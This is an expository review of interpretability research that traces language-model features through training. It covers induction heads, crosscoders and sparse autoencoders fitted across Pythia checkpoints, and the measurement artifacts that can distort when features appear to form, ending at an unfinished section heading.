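# Tracing the Representations of Deep Networks Back to Their Training

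## What does it mean to explain a representation by its training?

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random values for these parameters and changes them a little at a time to improve the network's performance on a collection of examples, called the training data. To understand what happens inside the trained network, we can examine its internal parts or study how training produced them.

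Much of this research uses language models, which are networks that read a text and predict how it continues. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The loss is about 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and about 4.6 nats for a probability of one in a hundred.

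The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. A gradient step moves all of them slightly in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of all parameters after step $t$, $L$ is the average loss on the batch of examples used at that step, and $\eta$ is a small number that scales the update. Optimizers used in practice refine this rule but keep its basic idea. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step, and the training trajectory is the whole sequence of parameters from the first step to the last.

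A network computes in stages called layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in this representation, such as the text being in French, usually as a direction in the space of possible representations. To check for a feature, researchers often train a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to predict the property from the representation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To show that, researchers need to find a circuit, a set of the network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

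### The induction head

The best-studied circuit in language models is one of the simplest. It occurs in transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Transformers have components called attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained how the circuit works in transformers with only two layers and called its main component the induction head.

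Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", and "Mrs" appears again some lines later. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" carries the information "preceded by Mrs". In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with this information at all earlier positions, finds the match at "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens: after A B, a second A makes B more likely. But in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that as induction heads formed during training, one model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

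They define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the score of the attended token (copying).

"Where did this attention head come from?" can mean three things. The first is when the head formed, which researchers answer by measuring the same thing at many checkpoints or by using tools such as crosscoders, which track a feature across checkpoints. The second is which part of the training signal built it. The loss is an average over many predictions, each of which pushes the parameters in its own direction, and an induction head may form only because of the pushes from repeated text. The third is which data the head depends on, meaning the documents without which a retrained model's head would be weaker or missing. Influence functions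 estimate such effects without retraining.

Answering one of these questions may settle very little about the others. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair gives the right token at 31.7% of positions in a standard training corpus. With that much repetition, the head can depend heavily on repeated text but hardly at all on any particular document, so deleting every copy of *Harry Potter*, for example, would almost certainly leave it intact.

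### Resemblance and dependence

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes finding training data that resembles an output from explaining what caused the output. A source is corroborative if it matches or supports the output. Corroboration does not depend on the model, since any other model that wrote the same sentence would get the same sources. A source $s$ is contributive if a model trained on the data without $s$ would have behaved differently from the model trained on all of it.

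Resemblance is much easier to establish than influence. The system in *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches the full training data of OLMo, a family of open models, and finds verbatim matches for a response among trillions of tokens in about 4.5 seconds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measures resemblance inside the model, by comparing the representation of an output with those of training texts. It disclaims any causal reading of the result, because influence depends on what retraining would have produced.

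The training passages that state a fact can differ from those that most influence a model to produce it, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, then searched all 365 million training passages for the sources of about 5,400 facts. A keyword search was much better than their gradient-based method at finding passages that state the fact. But when they gave the model one extra training step on a retrieved passage, the gradient-based picks raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for the keyword search's picks. Some of the influential passages seem irrelevant at first. For the model's correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top pick was a biography of a professor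 in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Perhaps the model had learned nothing about Shumye and inferred the city from his name.

Taking an extra step at the end of training only approximates removing a passage and retraining from scratch, which would take too much compute to do millions of times at this scale. Chang and colleagues also found that the influential passages and the fact-stating ones overlap more as models get larger and train for longer. Still, the difference between the two kinds of passage matters for features too. The texts that most strongly activate a "French" feature in a finished network resemble what the feature encodes, but the activations don't show whether training on those texts produced the feature.

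### Coincidence in time

Timing misleads in a similar way, and the induction head is the standard example. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts late in a text than early in it, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it gives at position 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, showed neither change. The researchers hypothesized that induction heads carry out most in-context learning, in large models as well as small.

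The paper itself lists reasons for caution. For example, the model may learn at this point to make its layers work together in general, and that one change may enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. The paper therefore reports two kinds of intervention. The first altered the architecture so that each head could match against the preceding token directly, which makes the first of the two steps unnecessary. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The second switched off induction heads in small trained models. In models built from attention heads alone, this removed nearly all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence remained mostly correlational.

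Şahin and colleagues instead changed the training signal. Their method, HAPAX, omits from the loss every position where the current token and the one before it repeat a pair from earlier in the text, so the model isn't rewarded for copying there. They trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting values, one normally and one with HAPAX, and compared them on random repeated sequences. By step 5,000, the normal model continued the sequence correctly 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A control run that omitted the same number of positions, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which positions HAPAX omitted, not from how many.

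They then tested both models on 34 tasks that copying alone does not solve, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. If such learning depended on the sudden arrival of induction heads, the HAPAX model should have failed. Instead, it averaged 19.5% against the normal model's 20.6%, and it did better when the examples in the prompt never contained the answer (22.1% against 15.1%). The ability emerged at about the same point in training in both models, even though the HAPAX model never showed the sudden jump in the loss difference.

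This is good evidence against the broad form of the hypothesis, but it leaves much of the original finding intact. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw was real, and induction heads very likely caused it, because their loss measure mostly registers copying. But it doesn't follow that induction heads also caused the other kinds of learning from context that appeared around the same time. HAPAX weakens copying without eliminating it, and the main comparison rests on one run of each kind, though two further seeds and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

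### Does a finished mechanism need a history?

In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, training dynamics researcher Naomi Saphra argued that explaining a representation usually requires knowing how it developed during training. The title compares researchers who study only the final network to naturalists before Darwin, who admired a bird for its hospitality to the cuckoo's chick. Saphra argues that without a history, it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have been useful only early in training. It may be a side effect that never had a function. Or it may have depended on an earlier structure, as a complex eye depends on light-sensing having evolved first. Experiments on the finished network do not fully rule out these possibilities, because an intervention usually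 tests only certain behaviors and puts the network into states that never occurred in training, where it may act erratically for unrelated reasons.

The induction head offers an example that supports Saphra's view. Even the HAPAX model has some heads that match prefixes, although its training did little to reward this. To find out why, Şahin and colleagues took the normal model at step 5,000, when it already had previous-token heads in an early layer, and fed that layer's output into the same network at its random starting values. The strongest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that stood out were among the top five at the end of normal training. The effect is small (a fully formed induction head scores above 0.8), but it suggests that the random starting values partly determine which heads end up matching prefixes, an influence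 that studying the final circuit would not reveal.

However, Elhage and colleagues explained the induction head without referring to its training history. They read the two steps off the parameters of a finished model and correctly predicted that the head would work even on random tokens, where the statistics of English couldn't help. Their models were tiny, with two layers and only attention heads, but the procedure is general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a program for finished networks in general, in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the description. A test of this kind can also expose a leftover. Of the ten heads in the HAPAX model that match prefixes best, six lower the probability of the token they attend to. Someone who looked only at where these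 six attend would call them induction heads, but measuring their output shows that they aren't, without any need for training checkpoints.

Saphra concedes much of this in the essay in The Gradient, agreeing that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. Saphra also agrees that causal claims need interventions, whether they concern a network's past or its present. (Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) later noted in *Mechanistic?* that the narrowest technical sense of "mechanistic" requires a causal claim.) The essay's practical proposal is only to run the same analysis on several checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense.

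The two kinds of explanation differ mainly in what they can predict. An account of the finished mechanism predicts what this network will do with a new input, or with one of its heads removed, but is little help in predicting how another network will turn out. An account of training predicts what another run would produce with other data, another architecture or another loss, but only roughly how a network will respond to a single prompt. It can also explain delays. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, small transformers that had to learn which token tends to follow which within each sequence first learned to count single tokens, and there is evidence that this simpler solution delayed the correct one. Each kind of account can also inform the other. Researchers could predict what would happen in a one-layer model with a previous-token step built in because they knew the mechanism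 needs that step.

### Why so much of the work uses Pythia

All of this requires checkpoints and a record of what the model read between them. Companies rarely release either. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, surveyed the model families in common use at the time and found none that combined public models and public data, the same data order for every size, checkpoints that can be matched to the exact data seen so far, and a wide range of sizes built alike. Checkpoints were scarce, with at least 30 per model for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. So they built Pythia, a suite of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Every model has 154 checkpoints, and a tool reconstructs the exact batch the model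 saw at each step.

Researchers can test how training data shaped a model by changing the data and repeating part of the training. Biderman and colleagues restarted from earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training, with most masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. Since the rest of the run was the same, the changed pronouns probably explain the difference. Because the order of the data was known, they could also test whether a passage's place in training affects the chance that the model memorizes it, and they found that it does not.

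Pythia is old for the field and its largest model is small, so results on it may not carry over to the strongest current systems. Its checkpoints can also be too sparse. After step 512, they were saved only at every thousandth step, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. If induction heads form in Pythia at the token counts that Olsson and colleagues report, only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, was saved while they were forming. Şahin and colleagues used Pythia's configuration and corpus, but trained their own models and saved them every 100 steps.

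## When do a network's features appear, and how can they be followed?

Researchers who know which feature they are looking for can follow it through training by fitting a new probe at every checkpoint. A probe for plural subjects will do little better than chance on a random network, and will improve as the network comes to encode grammatical number. But a probe can only find a property that someone has labeled. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to list a network's features without naming them in advance, but these are hard to compare across checkpoints.

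### Why two dictionaries do not line up

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and gives every feature $i$ in the dictionary a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features on any one token. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild $x$:

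$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder matrix, the directions and the two offsets $b$ to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The first part measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second penalizes using many features at once, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the vector has numbers, because networks seem to encode far more properties than they have dimensions, and only a few of those properties apply to any given token. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest.

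This formula doesn't fix the order of the features. Swapping feature 12 with feature 4,000 leaves the loss unchanged, so feature 12 at one checkpoint has no connection with feature 12 at another. Reordering the features isn't enough to match the two dictionaries, because they also hold different features. One may have a single feature for plural nouns where the other has one for plural nouns that name people and another for those that name things, and both may rebuild the activations equally well.

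Even two dictionaries for the same checkpoint can contain different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, in which autoencoders fitted to the same activations of Llama-3-8B from different random starting values shared only 30% of their features. So if a feature is missing from a later checkpoint's dictionary, the network may have lost it, or the second autoencoder may have divided up the same activations differently.

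### The crosscoder

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by fitting one dictionary to several sets of activations at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to the checkpoints of a single training run. They feed the same text to every checkpoint, so each token $x$ has one activation vector $a^\theta(x)$ per checkpoint $\theta$. The encoder pools all these vectors into one list of strengths, and each checkpoint has its own decoder:

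$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak strengths to zero. Feature 12 now has a single strength on a given token but a separate direction $d_{12}^{\theta}$ at every checkpoint. That direction can turn, lengthen or shrink over the course of training, and the feature keeps its number. The loss adds up the errors and the sparsity costs over all checkpoints:

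$$\sum_{\theta} \|a^{\theta}(x) - \hat{a}^{\theta}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\theta}\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\|d_i^{\theta}\|\big)$$

Here $\Omega$ is a smooth stand-in for counting, which rises from 0 towards 1 as a feature contributes more.

The decoder norm $\|d_i^{\theta}\|$ indicates how strongly feature $i$ is present at checkpoint $\theta$. Suppose feature $i$ responds to relative clauses, which the network encodes only from step 5,000 on. On a relative clause, the shared strength $f_i$ is positive, so the decoder for step 500 would add $d_i^{500}$ to its reconstruction even though the activations at step 500 don't encode relative clauses. This would worsen the reconstruction and increase the sparsity penalty, so fitting the crosscoder pushes $d_i^{500}$ towards zero.

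The height of a feature's curve over training is arbitrary, because doubling all the feature's strengths and halving the lengths of all its direction vectors leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Only the curve's shape is meaningful, so Ge and colleagues divide each curve by its maximum before comparing features.

They also checked the decoder norm against probes. For each feature in a small dictionary of 6,144 features, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict whether the feature fires, using only that checkpoint's activations. Probe error tended to be smaller when the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. As with any probe, this result shows what the network encodes but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

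### Before and after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Because the compute required grows with the number of checkpoints, they used 32 of the 154 available, taking all 20 saved before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder rebuilt the activations about as well as an autoencoder fitted to that checkpoint alone, so the shared list of strengths reduced accuracy only slightly.

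Some features exist before training. They mostly fire on one specific token, which is possible because even a random network turns different tokens into different vectors. These features drop sharply and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. They are the majority in the first two layers of Pythia-160M. In the middle layers, most features start to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and peak at various times after that. Some appear abruptly, and others grow over a long stretch of training.

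The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. To see what the network learns in that period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with two simple statistics of the text, how often each token appears and how often one token follows another. The predictions quickly came to match both, and the loss approached the lowest value that a model relying on such statistics could reach. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature phase.

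A measure of crowding fits this division. A feature's dimensionality is the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. The value is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and falls as other features overlap with it. The total over all features first decreased and then, around the turning point, rose again, to about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network squeezes the features it started with to make room for new ones.

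Most features that form during training also change direction around step 1,000. Their directions before and after that step are nearly perpendicular, and from then on they turn only slowly. This is less striking than it sounds, because many of these features hardly exist before step 1,000. Their vectors have almost no length at that stage, so the data do little to determine where they point.

To see whether features appear in a particular order, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three well-known kinds in Pythia-6.9B. They found 230 previous-token features, which fire after a particular token regardless of the current one. They also found 827 induction features, which fire on the second A in a sequence A B … A B but not on the first, and 822 context features, which fire densely within one kind of text. The previous-token features appeared first, mostly between steps 1,000 and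 5,000. Induction and context features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and the context features tended to be last.

Previous-token features appear before induction features, as expected from the two-step induction circuit. The dates are harder to reconcile with earlier work. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at token counts that correspond to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia, well before most of the induction features appear. Perhaps the general copying mechanism forms early and features for particular kinds of repetition follow. The crosscoder may also date some of these features too late, for a reason discussed below.

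Evidence that complex features generally come later is weak. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the top ten passages for each. The ratings correlated with the time of the feature's peak at r = 0.309. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

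Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature contributes to the choice of the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They multiplied the feature's strength by the gradient of the verb's score. In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns contributed first. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, appeared later and alternated as the largest contributor over the rest of training. So a model's accuracy may hold steady while the features that produce it change. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the task. Keeping only the top features restored performance on verb agreement but not on a harder task, working out which of two named people receives something.

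### When a feature starts to matter for a task

The decoder norm covers everything a feature does, and a feature may be strong for a long time before it affects a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, proposed a measure that depends on the task. They used sentence openings that allow one right and one wrong continuation, such as "The octopi", followed by "have" or "has". The indirect effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is how much the model's preference shifts towards the wrong continuation when the feature's strength is set to zero:

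$$\mathrm{IE}_i^{c} = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{right} \mid x)$$

A positive value means that the feature was helping. Setting thousands of features to zero one by one would be slow, so they approximate the effect with gradients. The relative indirect effect, which they call RelIE, is a checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

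With three checkpoints, a feature that matters equally at all of them scores about 0.33 at each, and one that matters only at the last scores 0, 0 and 1.

Bayazit and colleagues applied this to the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, which each have about a billion parameters. They fitted crosscoders to only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where accuracy or the overall pattern of activations was changing. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level until the end of the run.

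The features behind that accuracy kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important ones detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans" or "-ists". At 4 billion tokens, one feature detected plural nouns that denote people. A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 across the three checkpoints, so nearly all of its effect on the task came after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, early features often worked in a single language and later ones in several. One feature that mattered mostly at the first checkpoint detected main verbs only in English. Another, which mattered mostly at the last checkpoint, responded to proper names in six languages, including Arabic and Hindi. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complex.

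To test RelIE, they removed the ten most important features for each task, one at a time, at each checkpoint and measured at which checkpoint the removal had the larger effect. In Pythia-1B, the result correlated at 0.945 with RelIE and at 0.787 with relative decoder norm. In OLMo-1B, the correlations were 0.952 and 0.843. The test favors RelIE, which approximates the quantity being measured. Still, the comparison shows that decoder norm is a fair but imperfect guide to a feature's effect on a task.

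RelIE ignores the sign of a feature's effect, so a feature that hurts at one checkpoint and helps equally at another looks equally important at both. The crosscoders also reconstruct late checkpoints less accurately than early ones. In the three-checkpoint comparison for Pythia-1B, replacing the real activations with the reconstructed ones raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 nats at the end of training, so the dictionary may be missing more of what the finished model uses.

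### Matching separate dictionaries by firing pattern

Crosscoders assume that a feature fires on the same tokens at every checkpoint where it exists. Another method is to fit a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) and four layers. They recorded each feature's strength on the same 20,000 tokens, computed the correlation between every feature at one checkpoint and every feature at the next, and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They counted a pair as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5, and an unpaired feature as a birth or a death.

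Very few features last long under this procedure. Stecher and colleagues call a feature persistent if it is stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 such features, out of about 2,400 active ones at the end of training, and Pythia-410M has 49. By step 1,000, 73% of the persistent features in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were present. The paper concludes that the network forms a lasting scaffold in the first 1% of training, when features appear and disappear about 40 times as fast as they do afterwards.

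Part of this follows from the definitions. A feature can be stable at four of the six checkpoints only if it exists by step 40,000. When Stecher and colleagues require stability at all six, every persistent feature is present at step 1,000. They count this as support, but the requirement guarantees it. The measured rate of change also depends on how the checkpoints are spaced. The first interval lasts 1,000 steps and the next 9,000, so equal numbers of births would give the first a rate nine times as high. Births were in fact more common in the first interval, but the method cannot show when in that interval they happened, because there is no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000.

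The paper's most interesting finding is that the firing patterns of persistent features stabilize before their directions do. At step 1,000, their firing patterns already correlate highly with the final ones, but their directions are nearly unrelated to the final directions. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' report that directions shift sharply around that step. But the procedure selects features for stable firing regardless of direction, so the selection alone would produce some of this contrast.

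If firing patterns do settle early, it should be possible to predict at step 1,000 which features will persist. A simple statistical model did this moderately well. Given one feature that would persist and one that wouldn't, it ranked the persistent one higher about four times in five. Broad features, which fire on many different tokens, were the most likely to persist. The model was weak at identifying individual persistent features. Only 4 of its top 37 candidates persisted, though that is about nine times the rate expected from random picks.

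Stecher and colleagues also claim that the network depends more on persistent features than on others. To test this, they removed groups of features from all four layers at once and measured the rise in loss. They compared persistent features with two groups of similar size, "roots" and "leaves". Roots are broad features that did not persist and whose firing patterns include those of at least ten other features. Leaves are features whose firing patterns include those of no others. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

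| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for persistent features and non-persistent roots overlap widely, so the data don't establish that persistence matters there. An interval for the difference between the two, computed on the same passages, would be a sharper test. In Pythia-410M, removing persistent features clearly harms performance the most. But removing leaves harms it more than removing non-persistent roots, which contradicts the paper's description of leaves as a near-zero baseline.

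Results for Pythia-160M weaken the claim further, because the persistent features that are easiest to interpret have almost no effect on the loss. Of the 51 persistent features, 32 have a fairly clear meaning, such as sentence openings like "However" or "Although". Removing all 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats. Those 19 respond mostly to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, to symbols that stand for encoding errors, and to separators in web pages.

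### The output layer has its own timeline

Features in the middle layers affect the output only through the last step of the computation, the unembedding. This is a matrix with one row $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The score for token $v$ is the product $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the network's final activation vector. If these become $h'$ and $w'_v$ at a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

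$$(h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

A model may start to answer correctly because its activations have improved, because the rows have, or both.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) fitted crosscoders to the unembedding matrices of three Pythia models at 32 checkpoints, using token rows in place of activation vectors. This requires only the saved parameters, not text. To locate the main change, they combined six measures, including how much the decoder norms change and how far the directions turn. In all three models, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600. Shifting the six measures in time relative to one another rarely gave a peak as high (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B). The rows came to group tokens by meaning at about the same time. By step 1,000, a probe on the rows of Pythia-160M could recognize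 all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals.

The delay in the unembedding affects how researchers date a capability. He and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be plural. By step 512, a probe on the final activations distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Replacing the unembedding with one from another intermediate checkpoint didn't help. The activations encoded the subject's number along a direction that the unembedding rows for "is" and "are" did not yet use.

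Dating a feature by the network's correct answers can therefore place it too late. The indirect effects that Bayazit and colleagues measure also pass through the unembedding, so a feature may score low at their earliest checkpoints because the output layer cannot yet use it. An induction head's prefix-matching score avoids this problem because it is computed directly from the attention pattern.

In Pythia the learning rate rises from zero until step 1,430, and this warmup could be why so much happens around step 1,000. He and colleagues tested this idea for the unembedding by training four models with 31 million parameters each. Halving the warmup left the typical feature's peak at the same checkpoint. Raising the learning rate of the unembedding alone moved the peak earlier, from step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate to step 64 at the normal rate and step 32 at four times that rate. The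 final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. The experiment used one run per setting on very small models and tested only the output layer, so the warmup could still affect when features form in the middle layers.

It is also unclear whether the timing holds outside Pythia. In OLMo-2-7B, the same score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, a similar fraction of the run, but the peak was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

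### What the dictionary itself may create

All these life histories describe features of a dictionary, and a dictionary can show births and deaths that did not happen in the network.

Random starting values are the most obvious cause. Stecher and colleagues fitted an independent autoencoder at each checkpoint, so the turnover they measured includes the differences that arise between any two autoencoders, even when both are fitted to the same activations. As a rough illustration, suppose that two such autoencoders share a random half of their features. A feature must be matched three times in a row to survive a chain of four checkpoints, so only an eighth would survive even if the network didn't change at all. Some features recur more reliably than others, so the true fraction would be higher, but random starting values probably cause many of the recorded deaths.

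Crosscoders can split one feature into several over time, even though they do not require matching features between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found such a case in Pythia-160M, where the split feature fires on long stretches of repeated text and contributes to induction. Three features share this role in the smallest dictionary, and eight share it in the largest. After step 2,000, almost exactly one of them is active at each checkpoint. Someone who followed only one would see it appear suddenly and later vanish, although the network encoded the repetition throughout. Ge and colleagues call such splits rare and find them mainly among features that fire often. But if the crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B does the same, some of its late induction features may be replacements for earlier ones.

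Another problem comes from massive activations, the enormous values that a few entries of the activation vector take at certain positions, often the first token, in many language models. As a result, a single direction can hold nearly all the variation in a middle layer, 93% in Pythia-160M and 96% in Pythia-6.9B according to Delisle and Tan. An autoencoder can rebuild that variation with one feature pointing in the same direction, or with several that point partly in it and whose other components cancel out. If the autoencoder limits only the number of active features, both solutions are equally good, and each run settles on a different mixture. Removing one feature from such a mixture upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so these arbitrary features rank among the most important. In both Pythia models, only about 10% of the 50 most important features recurred in a second run,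 well below the rate for the whole dictionary.

How many features recur depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. When the loss also penalized the size of the strengths, as in the formula at the start of this section, 97% of the top 50 recurred. Bayazit and colleagues use such a penalty, so their crosscoders are probably less exposed. Stecher and colleagues limit only the number of active features and judge importance by removal, the combination most at risk. In one test, they replaced the directions of the final dictionary's persistent features with those from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M, slightly more than when they removed the features. They take this as evidence that the network spends the rest of training adjusting the directions. But the loss could also have risen simply because directions from a separately fitted dictionary would upset any cancellation.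 Repeating the experiment after removing the dominant direction could distinguish the two explanations. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction for ordinary autoencoders, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features recurred in the affected models.

A dictionary can also stop fitting the network partway through training. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found 612 active features at step 80,000 but only 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. The activations' variation had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the autoencoder could no longer represent them. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction was worse than replacing them with their average.

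This collapse distorts another of the paper's results, that the persistent features gradually organize most of the network. The share of active features linked to them rose from 45% to 62% over the same 40,000 steps, but the number of linked features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. The share grew because hundreds of unlinked features in the last layer were no longer active.

The choice of checkpoints and cutoffs can affect the results as much as the network does. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary of He and colleagues, 24% of the unembedding features are strong early and then decay. When they fitted a new dictionary to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. The sparsity weight and dictionary size had similar effects. In Pythia-160M, the share of features that last throughout training ranged from under 1% to 83%, depending on these settings. The period of greatest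 change was much more stable, falling between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. Estimates of when the network as a whole changes are therefore more reliable than estimates of when any single feature appears or decays.

Measured lifetimes are especially sensitive to how checkpoints are spaced. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present wherever its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and report that most features last for over 60% of the checkpoints. But 20 of their 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000, so a feature present only during that first 7% of training would appear in 63% of the checkpoints. A feature that formed at step 14,000 and lasted for the remaining 90% of training would appear in 38%.

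## Which parts of the training signal build a feature?

Knowing when a feature appeared does not explain why training produced it. A language model's loss measures only how well it predicts the next token, yet trained models also encode properties that don't help with that prediction. A well-known case is OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained the model only on lists of the squares played in each game, with no information about the layout of the board. Probes can still recover from its activations which player holds each square. The colors of some discs don't affect which moves are legal next, and probes can recover those colors too, though less accurately.

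Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless at a position if an optimal next-token predictor could do without it. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, they explain why such features emerge by splitting the gradient according to the route it takes through the network.

### Three routes for the gradient

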